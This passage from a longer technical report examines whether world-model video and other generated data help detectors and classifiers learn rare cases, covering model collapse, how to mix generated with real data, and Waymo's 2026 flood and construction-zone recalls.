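3. Have an agent built on a GPT-6 model edit the first front-camera frame of each clip by inserting objects or changing the weather.
4. Generate six-camera video from the edited frame, and train the detector on the real data and all the generated video so far.

The image editor may draw an object larger than requested or in a slightly different place, so the system fits a new box around what was drawn and uses that as the label instead of the original condition. The agent also sees the result of each edit and can try again. When it had to plan every edit in advance for comparison, 117 of 1,248 insertions changed nothing in the target area but still passed the checks. In one example, the training data kept a box for a pedestrian who wasn't there.

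The detector's mean average precision was 39.8% with real data alone. Regenerating nearly all the training clips without edits raised it to 41.9%. One round of chosen scenes raised it to 44.2% with about one generated frame for every six real ones, and three rounds raised it to 46.0% with about one for every two. In the second and third rounds, the agent also used notes on which earlier edits had worked. Without these notes, those two rounds together added 0.9 points instead of 1.8.

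Yao and colleagues used the same 150 validation scenes to choose the edits and to measure the improvement. They edited only training clips, so no validation image entered the training data. But the system chose objects and weather to suit those 150 scenes, and the agent's notes included scores on them, so some of the gain may not carry over to other streets. Testing the final detector on scenes that had no part in the choice would show whether it does.

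They also didn't train a detector on randomly chosen scenes edited in the same way. They compared the two selection methods only by the resulting edits. The agent inserted objects in 97% of cases when given the detector's weaknesses, and in 34% when it wasn't. The better detection scores could therefore come from targeting weaknesses or from adding many more labelled objects of any kind.

### Scenes the generator cannot supply

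As with other generators, a developer has to know about tree-hauling trucks before requesting a video of one. Yao and colleagues automate the choice of scenes, but only among categories that people have already labelled in nuScenes, such as bicycles and construction vehicles. If the recordings contained an unlabelled sofa in the road, the detector could miss it without lowering its score. Liu and colleagues' method partly addresses this problem, because a dashcam may have recorded something no developer would have imagined, but somebody still has to find that clip among many hours of ordinary driving.

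Generative models also tend to underrepresent rare cases, and their training data may not include a given object at all. To generate video of an object without any clips of it, Cheng and colleagues edit it into the first frame with an ordinary image editor, and the world model continues the video and fills in the other cameras. They show a bus replaced by a cement mixer and by a tree-hauling truck, but report no detector results for such videos. The object's appearance comes from the edited frame and its path from the boxes. For a mattress sliding off a roof rack, a developer would still have to work out a realistic path, and the generator would have to show the bending and tumbling correctly.

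Developers can also train the generator itself on synthetic scenes. *Cosmos 3* includes five synthetic datasets for this purpose, including SDG-DriveSim, which contains driving scenarios. A generator can learn from synthetic scenes about events that nobody has filmed, but it may also learn any mistakes in how those scenes look or move.

Developers who want dangerous scenes can push the generator towards them, as SAFE-SIM does with collisions, but pushing too hard makes the scenes implausible and repetitive. Suppose p(x) is the probability that the generator produces scene x and D(x) is a danger score. Guidance of strength w makes it produce scenes roughly in proportion to

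p(x) · e^(w·D(x)).

The table shows the effect on an invented generator that can produce only four scenes.

| Scene | Danger score | No guidance | w = 2 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady traffic | 0 | 90% | 37% | 0.1% |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 1 | 9% | 28% | 0.5% |
| Car cuts in closely | 2 | 0.99% | 22% | 3% |
| Car jumps sideways | 4 | 0.01% | 12% | 96% |

Moderate guidance gives a useful mixture, while strong guidance produces almost nothing but the impossible jump. Developers can add penalties for impossible movements, but only for the kinds they have listed. Yao and colleagues' approach has less of this problem because they look for the detector's weaknesses in real recordings rather than generated ones.

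In their survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, Zeng and Dong (2026) warn that better visual quality doesn't necessarily lead to safer behaviour when the model controls the car. Of the four retraining studies described here, only the one by Liu and colleagues tested driving. *HelloWorld* lists what a world model would need, beyond realistic video, to serve as the test environment: a calculation of how the car responds to its controls, traffic that reacts to the car, and measurements with the driving program in control. Cheng and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

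In all four studies, the team that built the generator also chose the test cases and the methods to compare it with. Liu and colleagues say they are releasing their generated data, trained models and code, which would let other groups repeat the tests on new events. The result for the tree-hauling truck would be harder to check, because the few known clips come from the team's own recordings.

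## Mixing generated data with real data

In the video experiments, Cheng and colleagues added one generated clip for every hundred real ones, while Yao and colleagues added up to one generated frame for every two real ones. A developer could easily generate and add far more. Whether that would help depends mainly on what the generator failed to learn and how far its output differs from real data.

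### How a generator loses rare kinds

Suppose there are 1,000 rare kinds of road hazard, each appearing in one image out of 10,000, and a developer collects 10,000 images at random. Each kind appears once on average, but by chance some appear two or three times and others never. The probability of missing a given kind is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%, so the collection contains about 630 kinds. A generator that copied the collection's frequencies perfectly would never produce the other 370.

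If the developer draws 10,000 images from this generator and fits a second generator to them, more kinds disappear in the same way. About 470 kinds are left after two rounds of fitting, 270 after five and 160 after ten. Images of rare hazards still make up 10% of each collection on average, but they cover fewer and fewer kinds. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) likewise finds that the expected frequency of each word stays the same under repeated exact fitting, even as the variation between runs grows.

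Kinds with more examples tend to survive more rounds. In the same setting, a kind with five images has an even chance of surviving about 13 rounds, and one with twenty images about 55. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to its original count, and concludes that forgetting is slow when there are many samples. Corner cases may have only a handful of examples, so they can still be forgotten quickly.

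Real generators usually lose rare kinds faster than this, because developers tune them to favour typical output. A language model at a "temperature" of 0.8, for instance, raises each probability to the power 1.25 and rescales. If there are only two options, one with a 1% probability drops to 0.32% after one round and 0.08% after two. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) note that guidance, which pushes a diffusion model's images towards their descriptions, also cuts off or narrows the tail of rare cases.

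### Model collapse, and keeping the real data

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this degeneration model collapse. Early on, the generator loses rare cases, and later its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write continuations, fine-tuned the next model on those, and repeated this for nine rounds.

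Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, was 34 after training on real text. It rose by 20 to 28 points when later rounds used only generated text, but only slightly when every round included a random 10% of the original text. The comparison isn't exact, because the models that kept real text also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five. The models also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and probably caused part of the loss of variety.

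Dohmatob and colleagues calculate how much a generator's missing kinds cost the next model. They assume that the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to i^(−β), and that a model gets a kind right only if it has seen it. A generator trained on T₀ real examples then learns only the kinds up to a rank of about T₀^(1/β). A model trained on T generated examples has an error of roughly

T^(−c) + T₀^(−c), where c = 1 − 1/β.

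With β = 1.5 and a million real examples, the generator covers roughly 10,000 kinds, and the second term is about 0.01 (ignoring constants). More generated data lowers only the first term. The developer needs eight times as many real examples to halve the second. Generated data can still help a developer who has far fewer real examples than the generator was trained on, because the generator then supplies kinds that the developer's own data lack.

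If a fixed share π of the T training examples is real, the error eventually falls in proportion to (πT)^(−c). Since πT is the number of real examples, only the real examples affect the error in the long run. In an experiment with the language model Llama 2, mixing in 2% of the original text at every round greatly reduced the damage from training on generated text.

Dohmatob and colleagues also ask which real examples are worth collecting, and call examples of kinds well beyond the generator's cut-off "worthless". The word refers to how the error scales, not how large it is. In the example above, kinds beyond rank 20,000 account for about 71% of the failures caused by a cut-off at 10,000, so enough real examples of those kinds would still remove most of the failures.

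In their harsher test, Shumailov and colleagues discard the real data after the first round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that developers more often add generated data to what they already have, and prove that this keeps the error bounded for a simple linear model. If each round's data replace the last, the error after n rounds is n times the first round's error. If the data accumulate, it is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times the first round's error, a multiple that never exceeds 1.65.

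In experiments with language models and molecule generators, error rose when generated data replaced the original data, but stayed level or fell when generated data was added to the original data. The larger amount of data did not fully explain this difference, because models still got worse when the generated set grew just as large but the original data was left out.

On photographs of faces, though, error still rose slowly with accumulation, and the generator seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition, and *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that earlier researchers identified eight. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that keeps growing. Another definition, the loss of rare cases, matters most for corner cases, and under it the face generator had begun to collapse.

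Two 2026 papers support keeping real data but also show its limits. *From Collapse to Improvement* finds that accumulation prevents collapse but cannot improve a model from round to round. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 improved on their starting quality whenever the mixture contained some real images, but at every round, a larger share of generated images gave worse quality.

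That experiment measured overall image quality, which could improve while a rare class disappears. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) forecasts the chance that a generator's coverage of a rare group falls below a set fraction of its original level.

Generating corner cases once and retraining a classifier on them is different from repeatedly training a generator on its own output. But the classifier can still inherit the generator's gaps, so the generator's training data matters a great deal.

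### Rare classes in ImageNet-LT

In *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification* (2023), Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues tested adding generated images to ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet cut to 115,800 photographs. Its 1,000 classes have between 5 and 1,280 photographs each, but the test set has the same number from each class. They used an existing diffusion model to bring every class up to 1,300 images, about 1.3 million in all. A class with five photographs therefore became 99.6% generated, while the largest class stayed 98% real.

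The generator took as input the class name and a random real photograph from the class. As the generator removed noise, the method steered the image towards higher entropy, a measure of how evenly the classifier divides its probability among the classes. Entropy is low when the classifier gives toucan a probability of 99%, and higher when it splits the probability evenly between toucan and hornbill. The aim was to produce images that still belong to the class but are hard for the classifier to identify.

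The table gives accuracy on real test images, grouped by the number of real training photographs in the class. The balanced loss corrects for unequal class sizes without adding any images.

| Training | Overall | Over 100 photographs | 20 to 100 | Under 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images, ordinary loss | 43.4% | 65.3% | 36.5% | 8.2% |
| Real images, balanced loss | 51.0% | 60.9% | 48.8% | 32.1% |
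| Generated from class names, balanced loss | 57.9% | 64.8% | 54.6% | 50.3% |
| Generated with classifier feedback, balanced loss | 64.7% | 69.8% | 62.3% | 59.1% |
| Stronger pretrained model, real images | 77.2% | 84.5% | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| Stronger pretrained model, with feedback images | 77.3% | 83.6% | 75.6% | 64.3% |

Changing only the loss raised accuracy on the rarest classes by about 24 points, and adding the feedback images raised it by another 27. The first two rows come from other groups' experiments, so differences in training may account for some of these gains. With the stronger pretrained model, the same images raised accuracy on the rarest classes by 5 points, lowered it on the most common classes by almost 1 point, and hardly changed the overall score.

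These classes are rare only because the benchmark's creators removed most of their photographs. The diffusion model was trained on a far larger collection, which probably contained many toucans. The experiment shows that a generator can transfer information about a class from its own training data to another model, but it doesn't show that this works for something as rare as a tree-hauling truck.

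Without feedback, generated images didn't always help. NICO++ is a collection of photographs of animals and objects in settings such as grass or water, and some combinations of subject and setting have no training photographs. Accuracy on the worst combination was 35.0% with real images alone, 32.7% with 229,000 images generated without feedback added, and 49.2% with the same number generated using entropy feedback. However, feedback increased the generation time on one V100 processor from 4 seconds per image to about 22, so 1.3 million images would take some 330 processor-days without batching.

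### Medical images and laboratory failures

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, studied patient groups and hospitals with little training data. They trained diffusion models on medical images and generated new ones for a chosen diagnosis and, in some tests, a chosen sex or hospital. They then trained classifiers on a mixture of real and generated images. They kept each diagnosis as common as in the real data but made the chosen groups equally common. In the 2023 preprint, they treat the ratio of real to generated images as a setting to tune for each application.

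The skin-disease test used at most 100 training samples from the under-represented sex. On patients like those in the training data, generated images raised sensitivity (the share of true cases detected) for three high-risk conditions by 27.3% relative to the baseline. On an Australian dataset, the gain was 63.5%. But that gain was magnified because the sex that was scarce in training was over-represented in the Australian data. The diffusion model had also trained on unlabelled images from the Australian source, so the test doesn't show how the method would perform at a hospital whose images the model had never seen.

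In a test on tissue slides, the best classifier was trained with both generated images and random colour changes. On slides from a hospital not in the training data, it beat a classifier trained with neither by 48.5%, but beat one trained with colour changes alone by only 3.2%. Colour changes, which need no generative model, therefore gave most of the benefit on their own. In the tissue and chest X-ray tests, classifiers trained entirely on generated images could beat baselines trained on real ones, but skin-disease classifiers depended more on real images.

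*Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025) tested how far generated images can replace real ones when detecting bubbles, a rare failure in automated laboratories. The training set always had 2,240 images, and the test images were all real. Accuracy hardly changed with up to 25% generated images and stayed at or above 99.17% with 50% to 75%, but dropped markedly with 100%. Even the small drop at 50% to 75% could matter, because when accuracy is this high, losing half a percentage point may double the number of errors. Each generated image that passed quality checks cost about two cents.

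### How many generated images replace a real one

The value of a generated example relative to a real one varies, because adding generated data reduces the error due to chance but biases the model if the data differ consistently from reality. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds that, for a linear model, the error from this bias is proportional to p², where p is the generated share of the data. This error remains even with unlimited data, when a half-generated mixture has a quarter of the error of a wholly generated one.

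A simple calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a developer estimates an average from N real measurements with variance 1, then adds M generated ones with the same variance but a consistent bias b. The expected squared error is

1/(N + M) + (M/(N + M))² · b².

The table takes N = 100 and gives the error as a percentage of the error with real measurements alone.

| Generated measurements added | b = 0.05 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 |
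|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 81% | 84% | 96% |
| 100 | 56% | 75% | 150% |
| 900 | 30% | 91% | 334% |

Adding 900 generated measurements helps a great deal when their bias is small, but adding even 100 does harm when the bias is four times as large. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) found the same pattern with images from a diffusion model, where the best ratio of generated to real images fell as the generated images became noisier.

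*The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026) tested 30 ratios of generated to real images for training a network that counts the branches of canola plants. With real images alone, the average error was 1.069 branches. The best ratio, 7 to 1, reduced it by 7.6%, to 0.988. Ratios from 7 to 18 gave similar results, but above about 22 the network did worse than with no generated images. Choosing the best of 30 ratios probably overstates the gain a little, so the improvement across a broad range of ratios is more convincing than the result at the best one.

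The clearest measurement of how much generated data it takes to match real data comes from molecular simulation. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) trained a diffusion model on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulated molecular movement. Estimates from the model's output stopped improving after about 4 nanoseconds had been generated, when they were as accurate as estimates from 0.25 to 0.5 nanoseconds of real simulation. At that point, 8 to 16 units of generated data were equivalent to one unit of real data.

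For ordinary image classifiers, *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (2023) found that accuracy improves much more slowly with added generated images than with added real ones. Generated images helped most when real ones were scarce, for example when training on ImageNet with fewer than half a million real images. Generators have improved since then, so this general pattern is more likely to still hold than the number of generated images needed to match one real image.

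### Why generated images mislead a classifier

Generated images may contain artefacts, such as unnatural textures, that show they were generated. In ImageNet-LT, a class with 5 real photographs gets 1,295 generated images, while the largest class, with 1,280 real photographs, gets 20. Any visible trace of the generator is therefore about 65 times as common in the rare class as in the largest one. A network that learns this trace can label the generated images correctly without learning what the object looks like.

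Among images without the trace, the original imbalance of 5 to 1,280 remains, almost as if the developer had added nothing. The injury filter may have failed in a similar way, since Redwood suspected that the filter had learned the style of passages written with Redwood's tools. Accuracy on real photographs of rare ImageNet-LT classes rose substantially, so those networks can't have learned only artefacts. But Askari-Hemmat and colleagues didn't test how much artefacts held the networks back. One test would be to check whether a network mistakes generated images of common classes for images of rare classes.

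The generator may also produce the wrong subject or style. Prompted with "sorrel", meaning a reddish horse, the diffusion model generated images of the plant. Prompted with "toucan", it produced mostly drawings, whereas the real images are mostly photographs. The first error gives the classifier mislabelled images, and the second trains it on a style it will rarely encounter. Supplying a real photograph along with the class name largely corrects both.

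Copying a photograph too closely reduces variety. Generating images from a photograph as well as class names gave a validation accuracy of 49.5% on the rarest classes, slightly below the 50.7% reached with class names alone. Randomly deleting part of the photograph's description before generation raised accuracy to 54.8%, because the images then varied more. Standard measures of realism and variety don't reliably identify useful images. Entropy feedback gave the best accuracy but scored worst on both measures.

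Generating equal numbers of images for every class also changes the class frequencies the classifier learns. Suppose the features in an image are 20 times as common among images of a rare hazard as among images of an ordinary object. A classifier trained on equal numbers of both gives the hazard a probability of 95%. If the hazard appears in only one image out of 1,000 in use, the correct probability is about 2%. The classifier is poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. A developer who knows the real frequency can correct this after training by dividing the hazard's odds by 999.

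The canola experiment shows that unrealistic frequencies can increase error. With 18,000 generated images, the error was lowest, at 0.912, when the branch counts followed a smoothed version of their real distribution rather than a uniform one. This was a bigger improvement than the best ratio had given. Equal class sizes suit ImageNet-LT because its test set is also balanced, but situations on roads and in factories don't all occur equally often.

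There is little direct evidence on calibration. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reports that a language model was much more confident on text it had generated than on unseen text. Ktena and colleagues warn that wrongly generated images could make a classifier confidently mistaken, but they did not measure this effect.

### Choosing a mixture

Developers should keep their real data and control how often training uses it. On ImageNet-LT, with about ten generated images for every real one, filling half of each training batch with real images raised accuracy by nearly 4 points. The network therefore saw each real image about ten times as often as each generated one. The experiments on model collapse support the same practice for developers who retrain their generator.

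The best ratio of generated to real images depends on the generator, so finding it requires a trial on real validation images. A few widely spaced ratios should be enough, since results changed little between 7 and 18 generated images per real one in the canola test. A smaller share of generated data is safer when several rounds of generation are planned. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that text models kept their performance with 10% to 20% generated data over one to three rounds, but got worse as the share approached 50%.

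Before generating images, a developer should try a balanced loss and ordinary augmentation, which produced much of the gain on ImageNet-LT and most of it on tissue slides. If generated images still help, the developer can avoid many false alarms by matching the images' class frequencies to those expected in use or by correcting the model's probabilities afterwards.

The final test needs real images and separate scores for rare and common classes. An overall score would have hidden both the 5-point gain and the almost 1-point loss with the stronger ImageNet-LT model. The test also needs more than one training run, because a single good result may be luck. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) found that results varied much more between runs with small generated training sets than with real sets of the same size.

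## Robotaxi recalls and simulated rare events

Most of the experiments so far evaluated retrained models on test images or in a simulator. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs several thousand driverless taxis, which encounter rare events on public roads. In February 2026 it announced a world model that can simulate a flooded street, and in April one of its cars drove into a flood. Waymo didn't say in the announcement whether it had trained its cars on simulated floods, so the incident doesn't show that such training failed.

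### Testing on simulated scenes or training on them

Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a large, varied set of videos and generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Waymo argues that most driving simulators learn only from a company's own recordings, while Genie 3 can also draw on videos of things the fleet has never encountered. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses) along with camera images. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

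Engineers can change a scene by describing the change in words, by moving the road users, or by having the car drive differently. For example, they can take a recorded drive in which the car gave way and check whether it could safely have gone first. The model can also convert dashcam video into what Waymo's cameras and lidar would have recorded.

Waymo published example videos but no measurements of how accurate the simulated scenes are. This omission matters most for the rarest scenes. For example, Waymo probably has no lidar recordings of elephants, so the model has to extrapolate from video what Waymo's lidar would measure.

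Engineers can use a simulated flood to test the driving software or to train it. If the software fails a test, they may retrain it, add a rule or change a map. Waymo calls the simulations a "more rigorous safety benchmark", which describes testing. But it also writes that its software is "mastering complex scenarios" in virtual worlds, which could mean testing or training.

Other accounts were more definite. Google DeepMind's announcement, which Gizmodo (2026) reproduced, described environments "to train autonomous vehicles", and Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reported that the driving software would train on them. None of these accounts gives the number of generated scenes used in training, or their effect. Waymo says its software has driven billions of simulated miles, compared with nearly 200 million real ones, but most of the simulated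 miles could be ordinary traffic.

### The San Antonio flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. According to The Next Web, the water then swept the car into a creek.

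Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its vehicles that ran the affected software and could drive without a person. No car had to go to a workshop, because Waymo owns the fleet and, on the day of the incident, had changed the conditions in which it operates. The filing describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop after detecting water on faster roads.

The car had therefore detected the hazard and responded wrongly. Training on more flood images might have raised the detector's confidence, but would not by itself have taught the car to stop. Seyam and colleagues found the same kind of failure in simulation, where a planner had detected the other vehicle in nearly all of its collisions.

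Slowing down is a reasonable response to a puddle, and a camera sees only the surface of the water. The car has to act on a probability. Suppose that driving into deep water is 100 times as costly as stopping needlessly. If p is the probability that the water is too deep, stopping is better when

100 · p > 1 − p,

which means whenever p is above about 1%. A car that thinks the water is probably shallow should still stop unless it is almost certain. The Next Web reports that the software had no rule forcing it to stop for water in its path, but the filing doesn't explain why the car went on.

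To train this decision, a developer needs scenes with water of various depths, each paired with the right action or a realistic consequence of the wrong one. Two floods can look identical even if one is half a metre deeper. A world model that produces convincing images of both would also need to predict when the car loses its grip or floats. Waymo's post describes generated camera and lidar data but doesn't mention how a car handles in deep water.

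Even if Waymo had trained on the flooded cul-de-sac scene, the training might not have transferred to the flooded road in San Antonio. A car normally enters a cul-de-sac slowly and can turn round, whereas on a 40 mph road it must decide earlier and may have traffic close behind.

### Weather limits and better flood detection

As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This narrowed the operating domain and involved no retraining, so later events provide little evidence about generated training data.

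The limits depended on knowing where and when floods would occur. In May, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove into floodwater during a storm. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the flooding began before the authorities issued a flash flood advisory, and that such alerts were only one of the inputs it used. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main.

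One passenger's account suggests that the Atlanta failure differed from the one in San Antonio. She said that her taxi first got stuck in a flooded church car park after trying to pull over there for safety, and that a Waymo employee had to reverse it out remotely. About 15 minutes later, she said, it entered a flooded road at normal speed. If she is right about the speed, the car may not have detected the second flood, and training on varied images of flooded roads could have helped. A developer may therefore need to improve both detection and decision-making to handle what looks like one kind of corner case.

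Waymo paused its service in several southern cities that month. When it resumed in San Antonio in September, it had updated the software to detect floodwater better and adjust the route, and had made its weather alerts quicker to respond, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). It opened the San Antonio service to all riders in October, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). The update is closer to a permanent fix than the weather limits were, but neither report identifies it as the final remedy that Waymo had promised in its filing, or says whether Waymo used generated floods to train the new detection.

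On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in the San Francisco Bay Area. CBS News reported in *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* that one Waymo blocked an intersection and another was disabled on a flooded road. Waymo suspended its robotaxi service that day and again five days later, before the next storms arrived.

Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the cars as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. A car that has driven into deep water and broken down has repeated the April failure, while one that stops in front of the water has avoided it but may now hold up an ambulance. If the September update made cars stop more readily, some of these blockages could be new failures that the update caused.

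### Closed freeway lanes

Construction zones show more clearly what happens after a software fix, because Waymo filed a remedy and then reported further incidents. The table combines events from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with those from a later recall, as reported in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Entries | What happened |
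|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | Drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered closed freeway lanes |

In June, Waymo decided on the first recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles. It attributed the May entries to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, putting too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both. As with the floods, more images of cones could address only the failure to recognise the zone.

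As a remedy, Waymo installed software between 16 and 29 June that recognised construction zones better, gave them a higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of closures planned in advance and gave its remote staff more ways to help. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. It isn't clear from the filing whether the better recognition came from retraining, or whether any of the training data were generated.

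In the autumn, Waymo's cars began entering construction zones again. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department noted that the new incidents came after the corrective actions for those in May. One of the cars had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo then stopped freeway driving throughout the United States and issued another recall, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. In late November, Waymo was still developing its remedy for closed lanes.

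These incidents show that the June update did not remove every failure of this general kind, but not how many it removed. Waymo recorded 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. But the fleet had grown, its freeway area had expanded in August, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. If the cars passed 500 closures in the first period and 5,000 in the second, for instance, their failure rate fell from 2.6% to 0.22%, but if they passed the same number in both, it hardly changed.

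The counts are also less informative than they look, because 12 of the 13 spring entries happened on two days. The cars all run much the same software, so a confusing row of cones may mislead each car that reaches it. A developer learns less from seven cars making the same mistake at one site than from seven mistakes at different sites.

Simulation has less of an advantage for roadworks than for floods, because roadworks are common on American freeways and a large fleet can record many real ones. They are corner cases mainly because the software handles them badly, possibly for reasons other than a lack of examples.

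### Stopping, then moving too soon

In two other recalls, the car again detected the hazard but did not keep responding to it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a Waymo that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo updated the software in late 2025. NHTSA is investigating whether the update failed, since most of the violations it is examining occurred after it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

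The other recall followed a crash in May 2026. A police officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. AutoSpies infers that the car did not retain the instruction once the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November.

Fixing this requires training on sequences rather than altered single images, because an image without the officer shows no reason to wait. A world model is well suited to producing such sequences, and could hide the officer for two seconds in one version and ten in another. Waymo hasn't said that it trained the fix this way.

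### Crash rates and the contribution of simulation

A recall doesn't count the failures that training prevented. If training on generated scenes had already cut Waymo's entries into closed lanes from 110 to 11, the public would still see only the 11. Crash rates cover all of a fleet's driving, so they are a useful second measure.

The best-known comparison comes from Waymo. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that the company says its cars have driven more than 170 million miles and have 13 times fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers do. Such crashes are rare enough that the exact ratio is uncertain. Suppose human drivers would have had 39 of them over the same distance and Waymo had three. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's expected number would then run from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the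 true ratio could be anywhere from about 4, which would still be a large improvement, to about 60.

A fair comparison also needs human drivers on similar roads in similar conditions. If Waymo suspends its service during storms, for example, the figure for human drivers should exclude driving in storms. Otherwise part of the difference comes from when the cars drive rather than how well they drive.

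Analysis from outside Waymo offers partial support. In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the Los Angeles Times examined federal data and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling. Crashes in Los Angeles still tripled in a year as Waymo put more cars on the road. *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) adds that the vast majority of incidents caused no injuries. However, these findings compare the cars with their own past record and don't test the claim about human drivers.

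A low crash rate is compatible with the recalls. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 times its cars entered closed lanes in autumn, so these would not raise its crash rate, although road workers were at risk in at least one. An average over 170 million miles also mostly reflects common situations, so a car could handle those far better than a person does and still be worse at floods.

Neither record separates the effect of simulated training from the effects of the sensors, maps, remote staff or the decision to stay off the road. Waymo could measure this effect by training two copies of its driving software, one with generated floods and one with the same number of ordinary scenes, and testing both on recordings of real floods that neither the software nor the world model had trained on. For construction zones, it could publish how many closures its cars handled correctly before and after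 each update, which would at least show whether the fixes worked.
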